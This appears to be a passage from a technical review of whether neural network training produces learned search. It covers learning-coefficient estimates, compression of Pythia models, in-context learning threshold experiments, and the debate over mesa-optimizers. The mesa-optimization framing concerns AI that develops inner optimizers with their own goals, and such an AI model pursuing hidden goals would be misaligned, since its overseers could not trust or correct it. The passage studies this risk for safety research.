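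### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

For real networks, researchers estimate the local coefficient by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, an algorithm takes a long series of small steps. In each step, it moves the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them back toward w*, and adds random noise. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at w*:

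λ̂ = n/(log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

For a single weight w, the formula gives a coefficient of 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if it is w⁴. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. With a million examples, if the noise raises the loss by 0.01 on average, the coefficient is about 724.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull toward w* must be weak enough for the samples to cover the region around the solution but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring solutions.

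Lau and colleagues tested the method on networks that only multiply matrices, and the estimates closely matched the known values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to smaller coefficients and higher test accuracy. A penalty on the squared weights also lowered the coefficient. Most of the networks had a training loss close to zero, so the estimated coefficient showed differences between them that the training loss did not.

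Weight decay and gradient noise both appear to push training toward solutions with smaller learning coefficients. No exact values are available for ResNet18, and Lau and colleagues trust the estimates only for comparing similar models that differ in one setting. Researchers now use the coefficient in this way to follow how networks change, for instance as transformers learn regression from examples in their input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a measure of effective local complexity.

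### Compressing the Pythia models

If λ measures how much information a solution needs, a network with a larger coefficient should be harder to compress. A computer stores each weight as one of a limited number of values. Coarser storage moves the weights further from their trained positions, and the loss stays low only if the region of good settings is large enough. From the volume formula, Urdshals and colleagues derived that the number of bits needed per weight is approximately

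(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε is the acceptable increase in loss.

They tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models they tested had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and they used copies saved from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each copy, they estimated the coefficient and then rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, choosing the range of values to keep the loss as low as possible. They measured compressibility as the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5.

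Copies with larger estimated coefficients needed more values. For each model, a straight line fitted this relationship over a long stretch of training, accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Other tolerances gave similar curves.

The linear fits left out some of the copies, and the results for other kinds of compression were less clean:

- Rounding without choosing the best range gave worse linear fits.
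- Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank products generally became harder as the coefficient rose, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training.
- Noise proportional to the size of each weight mostly did more damage to models with larger coefficients. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a more complicated picture, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
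- Removing attention heads, the units that carry out attention, gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

The linear fits are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because the estimated coefficient and the number of values both tended to rise during training. Any quantity that grew steadily with training would have produced a similar correlation. Urdshals and colleagues found that the curves looked much the same when they plotted compressibility against training steps instead of the coefficient. The experiment shows that the estimate behaves as a measure of complexity should, but it doesn't separate the coefficient from everything else that changes in training.

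A bigger problem is that the estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. If the largest model had a coefficient of 500, then even after a trillion examples the two-part code could describe it in about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, plus terms that do not grow with the data. By Morris and colleagues' measurements, a network of that size can store roughly 25 billion bits. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the serious problems with current estimates. The estimates also change with the sampling settings, and the only theoretically justified setting was unstable for these models.

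For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues compare copies of one model sampled with the same settings. They used different step sizes for models of different sizes, so the results can't be used to tell whether a wider language model uses more parameters than a narrower one. Within a model, the coefficient generally rises as the loss falls. Over this range, training moved the models toward more complex solutions, as one would expect if new knowledge and skills justified using more parameters.

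### Objections to singular learning theory

The most common objection is that the free energy describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner gives each region of parameter space a probability determined by its free energy, wherever the region is. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and it can't reach a large region if the loss rises in between. It also doesn't explicitly weigh the free energy's n term against its log n term.

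The usual reply is empirical. In the toy model of superposition, complexity rose as loss fell, both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when a network took more gradient steps on a fixed dataset. The ResNet18 results also came from ordinary gradient training. Urdshals and colleagues accept that theory explains the Bayesian case, while the evidence for gradient descent remains observational. The experiments that compared gradient descent with random sampling partly support this reply. Volume probably influences what gradient descent finds, but training may be unable to reach a search procedure even if that procedure has a large volume.

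Another difficulty is that λ describes the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, and real training stops well before then. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, but the second has a tenth of the volume at every small tolerance, which adds about 2.3 to the free energy for each such weight a solution uses. With a million examples, the complexity penalty is about 9,200 for a solution that uses 1,000 of these sensitive weights and about 8,300 for one that uses 1,200 ordinary weights, so the solution with more weights is favored. With 15 trillion examples, the penalties are about 17,500 and 18,200, so the solution with fewer weights is favored.

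*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* avoids this problem by estimating the volume itself at a chosen tolerance. The method needs fewer samples than estimating the coefficient does, and it works for networks far from a minimum of the loss. Lau and colleagues consider the exponent more important than the constant, which is true with enough data, but the amount needed depends on the network.

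The theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Consecutive words are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each full-length passage as one example. They say that the framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If learned search arises mainly during such training, the free energy formula is of little help in understanding it.

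A deeper objection is that singular learning theory does not determine which functions have small coefficients. Suppose a model adds a fixed table of a million random answers to the output of an ordinary network. If the table happened to match the correct answers, the network would only need to output zero. Many parameter settings do that, so the coefficient would be small, and the table would count as a simple solution even though writing it down takes millions of bits. Everything the theory proves would still hold for this model, including the preference for small coefficients, which would favor the table.

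A small learning coefficient is useful whatever form the learned function takes. For a Bayesian learner whose model can represent the truth, the expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable randomness, is about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With a coefficient of 500 and a million examples, that is 0.0005. This result is a proven link between a kind of simplicity and generalization, which Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing from explanations of deep learning. However, it applies to predictions averaged over many settings of the weights, not to a single trained network.

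The link explains good generalization only if the functions that matter in practice have small coefficients in the architectures people use. The preference for simple functions in randomly initialized networks gives some reason to expect this, though that preference depends on the architecture. For learned search, the corresponding question is how many weights a transformer would need to generate candidates, compare them and choose one. Without a loop, each layer that runs a search step needs its own copy, so a step of a million weights that runs in ten layers takes ten million weights. The coefficient would still be at most 5 million, far below the 140 million for 100,000 separate heuristics, but it would be larger than that of 3,000 broad heuristics that covered the same situations equally well.

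## Experiments that vary network width and task diversity

A network large enough to store every heuristic its task needs can still run out of training before it learns them all. Hubinger and colleagues included this limit in a toy model, where training can apply a total of P bits of optimization to a task with N instances. One bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining possible behaviours. If training uses all its bits on heuristics for particular instances, each instance gets P/N bits, whereas bits used on a search procedure benefit every instance.

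Suppose P is 1,000 and training must use ten bits on search for each bit that search gains on an instance. Search then gives every instance 100 bits, however many there are. Heuristics give each instance 500 bits if there are two instances, 100 if there are ten and 1 if there are a thousand. Search is therefore better when N, the number of instances, is above 10, regardless of the number of parameters. The switch is gradual if search has diminishing returns. For example, if using p bits on search gains 2√p bits on every instance, the best plan uses N² bits on search, which is 100 of the 1,000 bits for ten instances and 900 for thirty.

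Spare parameters don't undermine this argument, but it depends on two other assumptions. The first is that what training learns about one instance doesn't help with the others. The second is that training can add search in small increments, each requiring a known amount of resources, although a search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place.

There is no obvious way to measure P for a language model, so researchers have instead trained small transformers on families of simple tasks. For these tasks, they can calculate how a network would answer if it had memorized the tasks and how it would answer if it had learned the general rule.

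### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

The experiments study in-context learning, in which a network uses information in its input to do a task without changing its weights. For example, a language model does this when it is given three invented words with their meanings and then uses them correctly. Task diversity, D, is the number of distinct tasks in the training mixture.

In-context linear regression is the best-known test. Each task is a hidden list of weights w, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The network receives a series of inputs x, each followed by its output y = w·x plus noise, and must predict the output for the next input. Researchers draw D tasks before training and reuse them with new inputs in every sequence, so only the number of tasks is limited.

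A network could handle these sequences in two ways, both of them Bayesian. The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the D tasks seen in training. It scores each stored task by how well it explains the pairs in the input, and averages the tasks according to their scores:

ŵ_M = Σ p_d × w_d, where p_d is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − w_d·x)² / 2σ²).

The first sum runs over the stored tasks, the second over the pairs in the input, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor has the full distribution of possible tasks as its prior. Its estimate has a closed form,

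ŵ_G = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs seen so far, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It is an ordinary least-squares fit, pulled slightly toward zero.

For example, suppose each task has a single weight w, σ² is 0.25, and the training mixture had only two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. After one pair, with x = 1 and y = 0.8, the memorizing predictor estimates w as 0.997 and the generalizing predictor estimates it as 0.64. If the sequence comes from the task w = 1, the memorizing predictor is much closer. But if the sequence comes from a new task with w = 0.3, then after ten pairs with x = 1 and y = 0.3 the memorizing predictor still estimates 1.00, because w = 1 is the closest training task, while the generalizing predictor estimates 0.29.

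The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store D lists of weights, none of which the generalizing predictor needs. These experiments therefore test whether training produces a compact rule rather than a stored list that fits better. That is close to the question about search but not the same, because ridge regression compares no candidates. If anything, the memorizing predictor looks more like search, since it scores every stored task against the evidence.

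In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on this task and found that the networks switched from behaving like the memorizing predictor to behaving like ridge regression once the number of tasks passed a threshold, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss. Other researchers found similar thresholds in image classification, modular arithmetic and the prediction of random sequences.

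### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would ever learn the general rule when memorizing fits its training data better. They trained small transformers in three settings:

- Linear regression, as described above.
- Balls and urns. Each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball from the ones drawn so far. The memorizing predictor works out which known urn the draws probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts each type, adds one to every count and divides by the total.
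- Classification. The network sees noisy items with yes-or-no labels and must label a final item that matches one of them. The memorizing predictor recalls the label from training and ignores the sequence, while the generalizing predictor copies the label of the closest match in the sequence.

They varied D from 4 to 4,096 and compared the networks' predictions with both predictors throughout training. In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate values of D, a network first moved toward the generalizing predictor and later away from it, a pattern called transience.

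Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects with a single formula. They treat training as Bayesian updating between the two predictors, so that the network's output is a weighted average of their answers. The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

N is now the number of training steps. ΔL(D) is the amount by which the memorizing predictor's average training loss is lower than the generalizing predictor's. The constants γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates, and an α above zero means that each further step counts for less than the one before. (This α has nothing to do with the bits stored per parameter.)

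The last term is the complexity penalty, log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs for the two predictors. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and its stored data with four different programs, and used the size of the smallest file. K_M grows with every task the memorizing predictor must store, while K_G stays the same.

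Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network uses the simpler general rule. The first term keeps growing, and the network switches to memorizing when η passes zero. As an invented example of how the timing changes, suppose K_G is 8,000 bits, each stored task adds 256 bits to K_M, α is 0.5, and γΔL stays at 0.2.

| Tasks in training | Steps before memorizing takes over, β = 0.5 | Steps before memorizing takes over, β = 0.4 |
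|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,024 | 2.2 million | 150,000 |

Increasing the number of tasks 16-fold delays the switch by a factor of about 42 when β is 0.5 and 30 when β is 0.4. The true delay would be longer, because a larger sample of tasks covers the distribution better, so the two predictors give more similar answers and ΔL shrinks. The formula therefore implies that, with enough tasks, a network might keep the general rule for any practical length of training. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512 to see the switch, compared with 100,000 steps for smaller mixtures. In both of the longer runs, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

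The formula has only three adjustable constants, α, β and γ. For each combination of width, sequence length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues mapped a network's behaviour over 11 training runs with different values of D. They fitted the constants on 80% of the points in each map and tested them on the rest. Across 72 maps, the formula's predictions closely matched those of the transformers, with a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. Removing any one of the constants made the match clearly worse.

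This is strong evidence that loss and some measure of complexity together predict which solution a network uses, but weaker evidence about which measure is right. In three of the classification maps, the formula failed at low diversity, where the networks memorized more than it predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five, reasoning that copying from the sequence seems to be harder for a transformer than its few lines of Python suggest. The correction is reasonable, but it shows again that description length depends on the encoding, and a network's weights encode a predictor differently than Python does.

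In 2025, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues applied singular learning theory, which uses an architecture-dependent measure of complexity, to transformers trained on in-context linear regression. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, this work arrived at a trade-off similar to their own for the odds between the two predictors. In the free-energy formula, the complexity term is the learning coefficient multiplied by log n, so the penalty grows slowly with the amount of training data, n, instead of staying fixed, while the evidence grows in proportion to n. Both versions predict that the network learns the simple solution first and the better-fitting one later. Carroll and colleagues could test this only qualitatively, because they could not directly estimate the learning coefficients of the two idealized predictors.

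### Wider networks memorize more

The objection from spare parameters implies that larger networks should compress less, and these experiments support that. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention in each transformer layer, the networks kept memorizing at levels of task diversity where narrower ones had learned the general rule. In the formula, β fell roughly exponentially as the MLP got wider. A smaller β brings K_M^β and K_G^β closer together, and at β = 0 the penalty disappears. In the table above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 made the switch to memorizing happen 11 to 15 times sooner.

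The fitted β shows that one number can summarize how width affects the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, and that the penalty appears to weaken as networks get wider. It does not directly measure how much compression pressure a network loses as it grows, because β was chosen to make the formula match the networks' answers and was not measured in their weights.

A wider MLP could reduce the pressure to learn a compact search procedure in at least three ways. It can store more, it may memorize faster, and more settings of its weights may implement the memorized solution. Song and Ye found that in small networks trained on arithmetic, memorization time fell faster than generalization time as the networks grew. This would produce the same shift toward memorization even if the networks' preference for simplicity did not change. Separating these explanations would require widening a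 network while holding its memorization speed fixed.

The exponential shape is also uncertain, because Wurgaft and colleagues list only three MLP widths (32, 256 and 512 neurons). Extrapolating the decline to a language model whose layers have tens of thousands of neurons would be unwise.

An exactly solvable one-layer model shows the effect of spare weights in isolation. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) reduces a transformer to a single attention layer without its usual nonlinear step and trains it on linear regression, with a different task in every example. For inputs of 20 numbers, this model has 420 weights that matter. The ideal general solution is simple, since most of the weights are zero and 20 of them have the value 20.

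With only 210 examples, at least half of the independent directions in weight space have no effect on any training prediction. As in the linear model with two weights and one equation, gradient descent from zero recovers only the part of the solution that the examples determine, and weight decay can't recover the rest. The data can determine the solution in every direction only if there are at least as many examples, and so at least as many tasks, as weights.

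Training time matters in this model too. Bai and Huang show that the error along each direction shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature of the loss in that direction. When the number of examples is close to the number of weights, many directions have almost no curvature. A direction with a hundredth of the typical curvature takes a hundred times as long to learn.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer models on tasks with a nonlinear output. The kernel learner expands each input into a long list of fixed features and applies attention to the list. The feature learner applies attention to the raw input and learns a nonlinear function of the result. With 20 input numbers and features up to the second degree, the kernel learner has 229 features and about 52,000 attention weights, while the feature learner has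 400 attention weights.

The kernel learner could reach a lower error than the feature learner on tasks it had seen when the pool of tasks was small and training was long. The feature learner typically needed fewer training sequences to reach a low error. One would expect this pattern if extra weights mainly helped store tasks, but besides their size, the models also differ in that only one learns its nonlinear step. The predictions come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but numerical experiments closely matched them.

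### A race between two circuits

Limited capacity alone could explain the diversity threshold, because a network with too many tasks to store would have to learn the general rule. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested this explanation with a network that had ample capacity.

Nguyen and Reddy's task resembles the classification setting. Each item in a fixed set is a random list of 63 numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. A sequence shows 100 items with their labels and then repeats one of them without its label. A one-layer transformer can either recall the label from its weights or look it up in the sequence. They tested lookup with items that were not in the training data, and recall with training items whose labels did not appear in the sequence.

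The network recalled labels and could not look them up when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, but with far more it looked them up instead of recalling them. The transformer learned to look up labels even though it had ample room to store them. A set of 10,000 random labels contains only 10,000 bits. If the MLP has three weight matrices, it has about 296,000 parameters, which would hold about 230,000 bits at the capacity Song and Ye measured. Nguyen and Reddy also trained the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items and concluded that capacity did not limit it anywhere in that range.

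They explain this as a race between two circuits. In their simplified model, the MLP memorizes, the attention layer does the lookup, and the network adds their scores. Both circuits learn from the same errors. At first the lookup circuit strengthens at a rate proportional to c/n, where n is the length of the sequence and c is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. That probability starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. If the MLP finishes first, no errors remain to train the lookup circuit, so it never forms. If the lookup circuit forms first, it removes most of the errors, and memorization becomes very slow.

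The time the network takes to learn the circuit that looks up a label is proportional to the length of the sequence and doesn't depend on the number of items. The time it takes to memorize the items grew with their number to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The threshold is the number of items at which the two times are equal, so it should rise with sequence length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured the threshold at several sequence lengths in the full transformer and found an exponent of 1.41. They had obtained the 0.7 from separate experiments with the MLP, so the agreement is a real test of the theory.

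The result supports the main idea of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, that training effort can be limited even when parameters are plentiful. It also suggests that the toy model overestimates how quickly the training needed for heuristics grows with the number of instances. The model gives each instance an equal share of a fixed budget, which makes that training proportional to the number of instances, but here it grew more slowly. If a general procedure took ten times as long to learn, the threshold would rise by a factor of about 27 instead of ten. For a procedure that took a thousand times as long, the factor would be about 19,000, if the same power law held that far. Learned search might be such a procedure, in which case it would need extremely diverse training to be learned before the heuristics.

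How quickly a network finds the general solution also depends on its random starting weights and on incidental features of the data. The time to learn lookup varies exponentially with one of the attention layer's starting values, so a small difference in that value can determine whether the network learns lookup before it memorizes the items. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 copies of the network on 9,666 items, each with different random starting weights, some learned lookup fairly quickly and others never did, with few in between.

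The training data also made the lookup circuit easier to learn. Because the final item is always one of those in the sequence, the more common label in the sequence is slightly more likely to be correct. Following the majority is a poor heuristic, but learning it moves one of the attention weights in the direction that lookup requires. When Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every sequence equal numbers of both labels, many more networks failed to learn lookup, and the threshold rose greatly. If no similarly useful heuristic provides a first step toward a search procedure, having many tasks may not be enough for training to find one.

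When the supply of items never runs out, the MLP can't finish memorizing them, and the theory predicts that lookup always forms eventually. The same would apply to an inference network trained on an endless supply of synthetic questions. It also applies to some finite datasets in which a few items are common and most are rare. Under the skewed frequencies used in the capacity calculation, rare items that the MLP has not memorized account for most of the loss. Earlier experiments found that such skewed data favour in-context learning.

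### How the general solution disappears

A network that has learned to look up labels may later lose the ability. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this transience by applying much stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the MLP. Let w be the strength of the lookup circuit and λ the strength of the decay on it. (This λ is again weight decay, as in the penalty on squared weights.) Once lookup works, the loss is approximately

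c₃ × e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where c₃ measures how much of the training set the MLP has still to memorize. The best value of w balances the two terms, which requires w × e^w = c₃/λ.

| Remaining to memorize, c₃ | Strength of lookup, w, when λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

At w = 5.2, the lookup circuit alone gives the right label a probability above 99%. The MLP keeps memorizing, very slowly. As c₃ falls, the lookup circuit does less to lower the loss, but weight decay still penalizes its weights just as much, so it shrinks. By w = 0.09, its output is too weak to outweigh the MLP's arbitrary scores for unfamiliar items. Accuracy on new items falls to chance, while answers on training items stay correct. Without decay on the lookup circuit, w never shrinks and the general solution remains.

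In the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, which applied one penalty to all the weights, weight decay had the opposite effect and favoured the general circuit. Here, the memorized labels were stored in weights with almost no decay, so the penalty fell mainly on the compact solution. Weight decay favours whichever solution has the smallest penalty under the rule in use, so a compact circuit can lose if its weights are penalized more heavily. Nguyen and Reddy add that in larger models it is hard to separate the effects of a single decay setting on different circuits.

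Wurgaft and colleagues also observed transience without uneven decay. In their formula, the memorizing predictor's lower loss is enough for it to eventually displace the general rule. However, their networks often stopped short of full memorization. Gradually reducing the learning rate brought some runs closer to the predicted curve, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it worked with a 500-step learning-rate warmup and failed with a 5,000-step one.

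### One threshold from speed and another from capacity

The two explanations of the diversity threshold, speed and capacity, are compatible. Gibson, Cui and Reddy found a threshold for each in the same network in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network can memorize the tables and identify which chain produced the sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

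| Number of chains in training | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorizes and never learns the general solution |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | It learns the general solution first and later memorizes |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns the general solution and keeps it |

The lower threshold comes from a race between memorization and the general circuit, like the one that Nguyen and Reddy described. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how fast the network learned each one. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the chain's identity. Slowing the general circuit didn't change the architecture, so a difference in capacity can't have caused that shift.

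The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because networks near it take too long to memorize for the whole process to be observed. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the general solution appeared to when memorization began to lower the training loss further. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By that formula, the general solution lasts about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorized, put the threshold near 5,000.

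To find out what sets the limit, they traced the memorizing circuit. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence into a single list of numbers, called a task vector, and the second MLP uses it to retrieve the right probabilities. When they inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence into the network as it processed a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's table.

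They then built a simplified version of this circuit and varied its parts. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the task vector cut the limit by a factor of ten, but adding a layer to the MLP that writes it made almost no difference. The limit grew approximately exponentially with the length of the task vector up to about 100 numbers, which is enough to hold a chain's whole table. In a transformer, the task vector has to fit into the values passed between layers, so widening those layers could raise the limit steeply. Adding parameters in the wrong place, such as the MLP that writes the task vector, would hardly raise it. This is one reason that the total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a network still has to compress.

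With a long enough task vector and very many training chains, the simplified version of the same circuit estimated transition probabilities for chains it had never seen almost as well as the ideal general predictor. With few training chains, it memorized tables instead, even when the vector was long enough to carry the probabilities directly.

The networks learned the general solution only because the data again happened to contain a helpful bias. In a random chain, a sequence is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Gibson and colleagues showed mathematically that this bias and one other push the attention weights toward the general circuit from the start, before the circuit is useful. When they removed the first bias from a simplified version of the network, attention to the previous state grew much more slowly.

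The 2025 and 2026 results conflict on what happens above the upper threshold. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that a transformer trained on enough tasks only moves closer to the general solution. In linear regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks that generalized throughout 100,000 steps were approaching both the general and the memorizing solution, the latter faster. Their formula has no capacity limit, so it predicts that networks will eventually memorize whenever memorizing gives a lower training loss. According to Gibson and colleagues, a network keeps the general solution once there are more tasks than it can store and retrieve. Wurgaft's and Gibson's groups could both be right about their own networks, since 512 regression tasks may be well below the capacity of a transformer that can store thousands of chains.

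## Whether compact solutions are search: computation limits and what trained networks contain

Small transformers trained on many tasks learn compact general rules, but a compact rule, such as ridge regression, need not compare candidates. A preference for compact solutions therefore leads to learned search only if a network's weights can encode search more compactly than the alternatives, and search is fast enough for the network to run.

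### The cost of search at run time

A short program can take a very long time to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. With ten items this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, and with twenty about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Ivan Vendrov mentions this method in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, where he argues that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. Human programmers prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and if computation were unlimited, the shortest program for a problem would usually be some kind of search. But a neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each input.

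Vendrov's illustration is a network with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The goal of training is to find the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. The network does 5 billion multiply-adds in total, so if assessing one candidate took 10 million, it could assess at most 500. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a chess position has 27,000 continuations three moves deep, and the network could examine fewer than 2% of them. Memory could be a tighter limit. If each partly assessed candidate took up a kilobyte, only 100 would fit in memory at a time.

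The network would need good heuristics to choose which 2% to examine, and heuristics that good might pick a strong move without any search. Vendrov objects that search takes computation and memory away from these heuristics. He thinks gradient descent favors short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for this loss, and that training may well produce a loose collection of heuristics.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it is generally more efficient to do the optimization during training and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on run time to have the opposite effect from a penalty on description length, because heuristics worked out in advance help a system answer quickly. They conjectured that among all the Boolean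 circuits (networks of simple logic gates such as AND and OR) that solve a problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest sequential steps can be a mesa-optimizer. They called the conjecture speculative and offered no proof.

Ordinary training does not penalize run time in this way. A standard network runs all its layers on every input, so a procedure that needs 50 steps takes no more run time than one that finishes in ten. Vendrov himself noted, in reply to a question about minimal circuits, that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed. Search is therefore at a disadvantage only if heuristics could make better use of the same computation.

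Spare parameters therefore weaken Vendrov's objection to learned search as well as the compression argument for it. The network has room for the heuristics, which removes one reason to learn search, but computation is also no longer scarce. In a simple feedforward network, where signals pass through the layers once, each weight takes part in one multiplication per input, so a network with ten times as many parameters does ten times as much computation. If all the useful heuristics for a task occupy a tenth of the network, a search procedure can use the rest without displacing any of them.

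### Exceptions and replies

Vendrov's argument covers only procedures that evaluate candidates, so it leaves open that training favours other goal-directed mechanisms. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. He also allowed that training could favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. No heuristic offers a shortcut there, so search takes little extra computation, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it. Finally, he allowed that future training methods might have to compress a model's weights to fit through a narrow channel, as evolution compresses the design of a brain into the genome. This could happen if many machines with slow connections trained a model together, and it would restore the pressure toward short descriptions.

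Vendrov defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Most of the replies disputed this definition. Wentworth objected that listing possible actions and checking their consequences is only the crudest way to search. He defined a general search process as one that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Gradient descent meets this definition, although almost none of its work consists of evaluating actions directly.

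Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, also argued that general methods can make search feasible with limited computation. One method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and use the solution of the easier problem as a guide. For example, the shortest route through a maze without its walls is a straight line, and the length of that line can help decide which corridor to try first. This works for any start and finish. Another method is recursion. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can pass through Sacramento, so a procedure that finds routes can call itself to find each part. A network that already contained a general procedure could reuse it for such subproblems, which is another reason training might favour one compact procedure over many specialized ones.

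Vendrov replied that standard search algorithms, including gradient descent, typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, whereas a person may consider a few dozen and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. He also pointed out that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any possibilities. Another commenter thought the definition covered lookup tables, but Wentworth answered that it excluded methods that work for only a few problems.

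If learned search means comparing candidates by a criterion, Vendrov's objection is strong against a procedure that compares thousands of candidates but much weaker against one that uses heuristics to pick five and then compares those. One commenter expected large networks to end up with such a mixture, and Vendrov agreed that they might already be learning it. He would not have called it very search-like, because it would depend mostly on the heuristics that chose the starting point. The post *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that the familiar examples of search are clear enough, but that researchers do not know what "search" means when they try to describe the wider class of algorithms that worries them.

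The commenters also disagreed about existing systems. Vendrov cited AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a very strong system that probably does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Another commenter was sure that AlphaZero's policy network, which proposes moves in chess and Go, performs search under a broader definition of search. Vendrov was less certain about this network because it is trained to imitate the results of a search. Researchers have since examined the internal workings of a chess network of this type.

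### Loops and the reuse of weights

A search program is short mainly because its loop reuses a few instructions to generate and evaluate every candidate. A simple feedforward network has no loop, so it needs a separate copy of the evaluation circuit for each candidate it processes in parallel, and new copies for each further round.

Suppose that assessing a candidate takes a circuit of 100,000 weights and that the search considers 20 candidates in each of ten rounds. The last column of the table divides the total number of weights by 2,800, the size of one heuristic in the earlier capacity calculation, to give the number of heuristics the search must replace before it becomes the more compact solution.

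| Architecture | Where the network reuses weights | Weights needed for search | Equivalent number of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | nowhere | 20 million | 7,100 |
| Transformer or convolutional network | across positions | 1 million | 360 |
| Recurrent or looped network that also shares weights across positions | across positions and rounds | 100,000 | 36 |

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and a convolutional network applies them to every part of an image or game board. Either can assess 20 candidates with one copy of the circuit if it represents them at different positions. However, each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the result for one candidate can influence the choice of later candidates only in a later layer, which has its own weights.

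Separate copies are also harder to learn. Gradient descent adjusts each copy by its own effect on the loss, so improving the circuit for the third round does not improve the one for the fourth. The network has to learn the same step ten times, and a copy in the middle may be useless until the copies around it work. Recurrent networks and looped transformers reapply the same weights to their intermediate results, so every round helps train one shared circuit.

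Hubinger and colleagues expected recurrence to favour mesa-optimizers for a related reason. A network that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, so slow procedures are at less of a disadvantage. They suggested that a network that kept its state between episodes would have an even larger advantage, though such an architecture was hypothetical in 2019.

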